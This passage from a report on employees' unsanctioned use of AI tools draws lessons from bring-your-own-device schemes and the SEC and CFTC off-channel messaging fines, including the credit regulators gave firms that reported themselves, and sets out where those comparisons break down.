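Early versions of the software for managing staff phones could erase everything, including family photographs, which gave staff a good reason not to enrol. Employers therefore began to separate work data from private data. On a modern phone, work apps can run in a separate encrypted area. The employer can stop people from copying text out of that area and can erase the area without affecting anything else. It does not need to see the worker's private apps.

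The US government took up the idea in August 2012, when the White House published a BYOD toolkit for federal agencies. The toolkit did not oblige any agency to allow personal devices. It described three ways to do so:

- **Virtualisation:** the data stay on the agency's servers, and the device only displays them.
- **Walled garden:** the data sit in a secure app, apart from everything private.
- **Limited separation:** work and private data mix on the device, subject to minimum security rules.

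In 2023 the standards agency NIST published a practical guide to using personal devices at work. Its approach combines management software with separate work areas, and is meant to protect the worker's privacy as well as the employer's security.

It has become normal for employers to let staff use personal phones for work. In a 2018 study, 31 per cent of companies issued no phones and relied entirely on employees' own, while only 17 per cent issued one to every employee. Among organisations with a bring-your-own-device policy, 89 per cent paid towards the cost, at an average of $36 a month.

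There is much less evidence that these policies made data safer. More than half of the 1,600 senior technology buyers in one IDG survey reported serious violations involving personal devices, and another survey found that only a fifth of employees had signed a BYOD policy. Neither survey compared employers that permitted personal devices with similar employers that did not. Employees also don't always use their own devices when they are allowed to. When the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission introduced its policy in 2012, many employees kept their government BlackBerrys, partly because they worried about the bills.

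The nearest equivalent for AI is a company account that a worker can use on a private phone. The employer can then control the conversations without controlling the whole phone. As with BYOD, staff will want to know what the employer can see and who pays.

### Private messages on Wall Street

Private messaging is the closest precedent for missing AI logs, because in both cases staff do ordinary work through a channel that their employer does not record. American brokers have had to keep business records since the 1930s. When their staff moved to text messages and WhatsApp, many of those records ended up on personal phones.

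In December 2021 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, fined the brokerage arm of JPMorgan Chase $125 million. The SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* (2021) describes how employees across the firm openly used their own phones for work messages from at least January 2018 to November 2020. Managing directors and other supervisors, who were supposed to enforce the rules, did the same.

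The missing messages also affected other investigations. When the SEC asked JPMorgan for documents, the firm often did not search employees' personal devices, so investigators received some evidence late and some not at all. The CFTC (2021), which regulates derivatives, fined the bank another $75 million.

The SEC then looked at other firms, and in September 2022 it announced penalties of more than $1.1 billion against 16 of them, including units of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Citigroup (SEC, 2022). The firms had collected messages from the personal devices of a sample of bankers and traders, and the SEC found unrecorded business messages at all 16. The CFTC imposed over $710 million in penalties on the same day, according to Reed Smith's *SEC and CFTC Charge Several Firms with Recordkeeping Failures*.

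| Date | SEC cases | SEC penalties |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | JPMorgan's brokerage arm | $125 million |
| September 2022 | 16 firms | Over $1.1 billion |
| September 2024 | 12 firms | $88 million |
| All cases since October 2021 | 95 actions | $2.3 billion |

Penalties from both regulators total at least $3.1 billion, even when the CFTC's part includes only those from 2021 and September 2022. JPMorgan and the 16 firms account for more than half of the SEC's part.

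These cases are more useful for learning how to find unrecorded use than for estimating how common it is, because the SEC did not publish what proportion of each sample had sent such messages. Its method did not depend on network records. An employer could similarly ask a random sample of staff to show which AI tools they had used for work, provided that local law allowed it and staff had some protection from punishment.

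Government officials have avoided official channels too. In December 2025 the US Defense Department's inspector general reported on Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's use of Signal, a commercial messaging app. Hegseth had used a personal phone to send details of planned air strikes in Yemen a few hours beforehand, and the department had not kept the messages as official records. Some had been deleted automatically, so the investigators relied partly on a copy published in The Atlantic. The magazine had the messages because an official had added its editor to the chat by mistake.

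### Credit for firms that came forward

The SEC imposed much smaller penalties on firms that reported themselves. Jones Day's *SEC Reaffirms Importance of Self-Reporting and Cooperation, but Benefits Remain Ambiguous* (2024) describes a talk by Sanjay Wadhwa, then deputy director of enforcement, who called self-reporting the most important factor in setting a penalty. His example was a firm that paid $2.5 million, the smallest penalty up to that point. The law firm Alston & Bird (2024) notes that some firms paid 10 per cent of what comparable firms had paid.

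Qatalyst Partners, an investment bank, paid no penalty because it had investigated itself in response to the SEC's recent cases, reported what it found and tried hard to comply, according to the SEC's *Eleven Firms to Pay More Than $88 Million Combined* (2024). Its senior leaders had been among those sending unrecorded messages, and the practice had continued after the JPMorgan case became public. In a separate case, an investment adviser also avoided a penalty by reporting itself, according to Seward & Kissel (2024).

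The size of the discount for self-reporting is hard to judge from the published penalties. Canaccord and Regions reported themselves and paid $1.25 million and $750,000 respectively. In the same round, Alpaca and Focused Wealth Management did not get credit for self-reporting but paid less, at $400,000 and $325,000. Differences in firm size, or in how much each firm failed to record, could explain this.

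A simple calculation shows when such a discount should persuade a firm to come forward. Suppose that a firm which reports itself pays a fraction c of the full penalty, and that one which stays silent has a chance p of being caught and paying all of it. Reporting is cheaper when:

p > c

With a 90 per cent discount on its fine, a firm should report itself if it puts its chance of being caught above 10 per cent. With a 50 per cent discount, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. This calculation leaves out lawyers' fees and damage to the firm's reputation, but it shows that leniency works only alongside a believable threat of detection. Staff have little reason to declare unapproved AI tools under an amnesty if their employer has no way to detect them.

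### When the regulator changed its mind

In an April 2026 statement, reprinted in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the SEC criticised the campaign's 95 actions as a misallocation of resources that "identified no direct investor harm". Under its new chairman, Paul Atkins, the agency prefers to pursue fraud.

The objection that the penalties came without proof of harm has some force. They punished missing records, whatever the messages said, and $2.3 billion is a lot of money for that. But investigators cannot find harm in messages that nobody kept, and the SEC said in 2021 that JPMorgan's recordkeeping failures had hindered several of the agency's investigations. The lack of proven harm is therefore weak evidence of whether the messages were harmful.

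The change did not help firms that had already paid. Several asked the SEC to match their settlements to the better terms that later firms had received, and it refused, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). The change also did not end the duty to keep records. Law360's *SEC's 2026 Agenda Eyes Exec Comp, Recordkeeping Reforms* reports that the SEC is considering changes to the rules for brokers. *The SEC Changed Focus, FINRA Has Not* (Sullivan, 2026) points out that FINRA, the industry body that supervises brokers, has not followed the SEC's change of focus.

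It is unclear how much the fines changed behaviour. Law360's *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance* argues that they made firms try harder to keep records, and Qatalyst's internal investigation is a good example. But firms could try harder without their staff sending fewer private messages. A fall in the number of cases would not prove that behaviour had improved either, because the regulator might have stopped looking.

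Repeated samples would be better evidence, but they would have to be large. Suppose a firm checks 100 randomly chosen employees and finds that 60 have used a private app for business. After a year of training, it checks another 100 and finds that 45 have. The apparent fall is 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14, so the true fall could be anywhere from about 1 to 29 points. An employer that tried to measure unsanctioned AI use this way would face the same problem.

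### Lessons that carry over to AI

Employers should give staff a usable, approved way to use AI, as Bank of America did with personal computers and most companies eventually did with phones. People used these devices because they were useful, and in both cases employers came to accept them. Some staff will probably still use other AI tools, but the employer can reasonably ask them to use the approved one. For example, a rule against private messaging is easier to defend when staff have an app that records messages and that their clients also use.

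It also makes sense to find out what staff are using before forbidding it. An employer that starts with a ban learns little about why people wanted the tool. Klotz and colleagues list several ways to find unofficial tools without close surveillance, including staff surveys and help desk requests. They also report that employees may come forward when IT departments offer support for such tools. The employer can then choose among the outcomes in the study of 27 systems. For instance, it could replace a consumer chatbot with a company account but let a team keep a well-made script it wrote, provided the team documents it.

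The most dangerous uses are an exception, and the review accepts strict prohibition for critical processes and highly regulated businesses.

Managers need to be answerable for what their teams use. At JPMorgan, supervisors themselves broke the messaging rule, and surveys suggest that senior staff are also the most likely to use unapproved AI. Other staff are unlikely to follow a rule for long if their managers openly ignore it. However, the messaging cases do not show that holding individual managers to account works, because the firms paid these penalties.

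A company that punishes managers whenever someone discovers an unapproved tool in their team gives them a reason not to look. It would be better to make managers responsible for keeping an honest list of the tools in use, and to treat a tool they report more leniently than one that security staff find. The SEC took roughly this approach, treating firms that reported their own violations more leniently.

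### Where the comparison fails

Bring-your-own-device (BYOD) schemes work because the employer controls access to its own mail and files and can block a phone that fails a check. That control doesn't apply when a worker reads a contract on an office screen and types a question about it into an AI tool on a private phone, because the phone doesn't need access to the company's systems. Enrolling the phone later doesn't give the employer control of that conversation. Remote erasure removes company data from the phone, but the text the worker entered remains with the AI provider, and usually only the account holder can ask for its deletion.

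Colleagues or clients who receive a private message may keep a copy, complain about it or hand it to an investigator. The Atlantic could publish the Signal chat because its editor was in it. A chatbot conversation has no other human participant who could disclose it. The provider may keep a copy, and the worker's account may show a full history, so the record can be better than that of a disappearing message. But the employer can ask for it only if it knows the account exists.

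Agents also make shadow IT much easier to build. Many older systems needed an enthusiast who could program or a consultant with a budget, which limited their number and made them easier to notice. Canale and Soulis cite a 2026 McKinsey survey in which nearly a third of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying software because it could build its own with AI agents. They also cite a security vendor's data on nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which about half the developers had installed at least one server that connects agents to tools. These figures include approved use, so they show how easy building has become rather than how much of it is unsanctioned. A company with 2,000 employees can expect to enrol a few thousand phones at most, but the number of scripts its employees' agents might write has no similar limit.

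Such tools may also be harder to take over. Klotz and colleagues describe how a shadow system can fail when the one employee who understands it leaves. If an agent wrote the system, perhaps no employee ever understood it. An IT department that wants to keep a useful tool would have to read the code to work out what it does, and might find it cheaper to build a new one.

Local AI models resemble spreadsheets, the oldest form of shadow IT, more than they resemble cloud software. Neither a spreadsheet nor a model running on a laptop leaves the bill or the trail of web traffic that a cloud subscription does. However, someone who doubts a figure in a spreadsheet can trace it through the formulas, whereas an answer pasted from a local model into a report carries no record of how it was produced.
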